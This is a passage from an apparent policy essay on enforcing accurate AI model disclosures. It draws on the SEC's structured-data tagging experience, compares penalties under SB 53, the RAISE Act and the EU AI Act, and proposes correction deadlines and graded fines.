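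Xu compared the two groups over the four quarters before and after that date, using 19,904 annual and quarterly reports. Of these, 2.5% drew a comment letter. In the simplest version of the analysis, the switch raised the chance of a letter by 1.5 percentage points. Xu's reported increase of 52% comes from a different statistical model. Letters to the larger companies also covered more topics than before.

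Xu attributes the effect to software saving the staff time. About 400 people review company filings at the SEC, and filings received per reviewer rose from 1,631 in 2018 to 1,832 in 2020. The effect seemed stronger in offices responsible for more companies, as one would expect if time was short, but the difference could be due to chance. Xu also concludes that letters arrived sooner. That conclusion is doubtful because the coefficient is negative, which in the kind of model Xu used would normally mean that letters arrived later.

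Large and small companies differ in many ways, and the last months of the study overlap with the start of the pandemic. Xu found no effect when pretending the switch had happened in 2017, or when comparing only smaller companies that hadn't switched. These tests make a coincidence less likely, but something else could still have affected only large companies in 2019 and 2020.

The letters could be about anything in a report, so the study doesn't show that the SEC became stricter about tags. Both groups had been tagging their accounts for years, so the 1.5 points measure the effect of moving the tags into the readable document. The effect of having tags at all could be larger or smaller.

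An AI regulator would have far fewer reports to read than the SEC, but each may run to hundreds of pages. With structured fields, its staff could quickly list every score that lacks a stated number of attempts and ask the developers about the missing numbers. If the regulator published the questions and answers, as the SEC does, other developers could fix the same omission without waiting for a letter.

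### Who can punish a false AI disclosure

The main AI laws already provide for penalties, and regulators can impose them without a data format.

| Law | Who can act | Maximum penalty | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general, through a civil lawsuit | $1 million per violation | In force since January; the state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in |
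| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, through a civil lawsuit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No action possible before 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |

California can penalize a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own safety framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is. Smaller frontier developers must not make false statements about catastrophic risk either, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

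Many errors in a model card would fall outside the ban on false statements. If a developer published 41% instead of 14% for a test of freelance work, the statement would be false but might have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Consumer-protection or securities law might still apply. The lawsuit against OpenAI offers little guidance because it arose from a break-in, not a wrong figure in a report.

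California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith resembles wording that the SEC considered and then shortened, so California may face the arguments about "reasonable" effort that the SEC wanted to avoid. The exception also has no end date and doesn't explicitly depend on prompt correction. A developer that publishes a false statement in good faith and later learns the truth has less incentive to correct it than a company had under Rule 406T, although leaving the statement online might eventually count as misleading.

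The EU goes further by allowing the Commission to fine a developer for negligence as well as for intentional violations. The grounds include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request. A developer that misreads its own test logs when answering such a request could therefore be fined even if it did not intend to deceive.

### When carelessness is cheaper than checking

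A developer that thinks only about money will compare the cost of checking its disclosures with the penalty it expects for not checking. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For a fine of $1 million and a 10% chance of detection, that is:

$1,000,000 × 0.10 = $100,000

Suppose careful checking costs $250,000 a year, roughly as much as one specialist. The developer would save $150,000 on average by not checking. The table varies both figures and adds the chance of detection at which checking starts to save money. The EU row assumes a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion.

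| Penalty | 2% chance of detection | 10% chance | 50% chance | Chance at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | 25% |
| $3 million | $60,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million | 8.3% |
| $300 million (EU) | $6 million | $30 million | $150 million | 0.08% |

These figures probably overstate the deterrent. They assume that the developer would certainly commit a violation without checks, that checking would prevent it, and that the court or regulator would impose the maximum penalty. If carelessness leads to a punishable statement only one year in five, the expected penalty of $100,000 falls to $20,000. But a developer that makes ten false statements could face ten penalties. It might also lose customers, which could cost far more than $1 million. For the developers SB 53 calls large, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

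A regulator usually can't change the maximum penalty, but it can raise the chance of detection. If one of a developer's 200 published results is false, a regulator that examines the full logs of 20 results chosen at random has a 10% chance of picking the false one. Examining 50 raises the chance to 25%, and a $1 million penalty would then just cover the cost of checking. This assumes that the logs are complete and that the reviewers recognise the problem.

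The same calculation shows why the penalty for an honest correction should be small. A developer that finds a false statement in last month's report still faces an expected penalty of $100,000 if it stays silent. If admitting the error brings a guaranteed fine of $150,000, silence is cheaper. A regulator that wants errors reported therefore has to charge much less for a prompt correction than for concealment. Rule 406T did this by protecting only companies that corrected their mistakes.

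### Choices for a new scheme

The following choices are inferences from the SEC's experience, since no AI regulator has yet enforced a tagging scheme like this one.

The SEC's grace period is worth copying because it gave each company 24 months but set a final date for everyone. A late starter gets time to learn, but nobody can extend the protection indefinitely. AI developers may need only 12 months, since many release several models a year and would get plenty of practice. The protection should cover mistakes in the data, such as a wrong unit or a score that doesn't match the document, but not false statements in the document itself, which developers could already avoid before anyone asked them for data.

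A day or two is enough to correct a typing error, but a developer that suspects a faulty test may have to run it again. It could mark the result "under review" within two days and then have 30 days to confirm, correct or withdraw it. The time allowed should be counted from when the developer learns of the problem, but that date is often hard to prove. Harris and Morsfield suggest making companies fix errors that others report to them. This would help because a dated notice from the regulator or an outside researcher shows when the developer knew. The developer should be able to reject a mistaken notice if it publishes its reason.

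EDGAR shows its warnings only to the company that filed. A public history of corrections would also help people who have already used the wrong figure. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 41% on 1 June for a test it ran on 12 May, and corrects it to 14% on 20 June. Each version needs to show the test date and the dates when that version was public. A customer who bought access to the model on 10 June could then prove that the published score was 41% at the time.

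*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) proposes a similar design for a German national register of AI systems. The register would time-stamp every entry, keep each version and let users send feedback. An AI disclosure register could add a field for who found each error. But regulators shouldn't rank developers by their number of corrections, because the developer with the fewest might never look for mistakes.

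**Penalties that separate error from deceit.** The consequences could depend on what the developer knew and what it did next:

| What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer made an honest error and corrected it by the deadline | Public correction and no fine |
| The developer knew of an error and left it | A fine that grows each day until the correction |
| The developer filed nothing | A fixed daily charge that starts automatically |
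| The developer knew the statement was false when it published it | A fine up to the maximum, and an outside check of its other results |

The charge for missing reports would serve the same purpose as the SEC's ban on short-form registration, which has no obvious equivalent in AI law. Voluntary registers show why such a penalty is necessary. Peljto and colleagues cite research finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had entered nothing in the country's algorithm register. They also note that a European standard for such registers labels some fields "required", but nobody can enforce the label because participation is voluntary.

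Daily charges could still encourage a developer to file a poor report just to stop the charges. A report should therefore count as filed only if it passes the automatic checks, except for incident reports, where speed matters more. If a developer makes the same honest error in four reports, inexperience is hardly an excuse by the fourth, and the regulator could require it to have someone else check the next one.

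Officials who rely on a field will notice when it is wrong. US bank regulators used their tagged reports in daily supervision, but the SEC seems to have been slower to use its data. In September 2013 the chairman of the House Oversight Committee accused the SEC of failing to build the data into its reviews while paying for commercial databases (*Issa Questions SEC On Delay in Data Use*, 2013). The accusation may have been too broad, because in the same month Bolton and colleagues described SEC staff using the data to screen companies for unusual accounts.

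Congress later required the SEC to report twice a year on how its staff and the public use machine-readable data. The requirement, enacted in December 2022, expires after seven years (SEC, 2026). An AI regulator could report in the same way from the start, listing the questions, inspections and penalties that began with data in a particular field. If nobody has used a field for several years, the regulator could drop it and spend the time checking the others.
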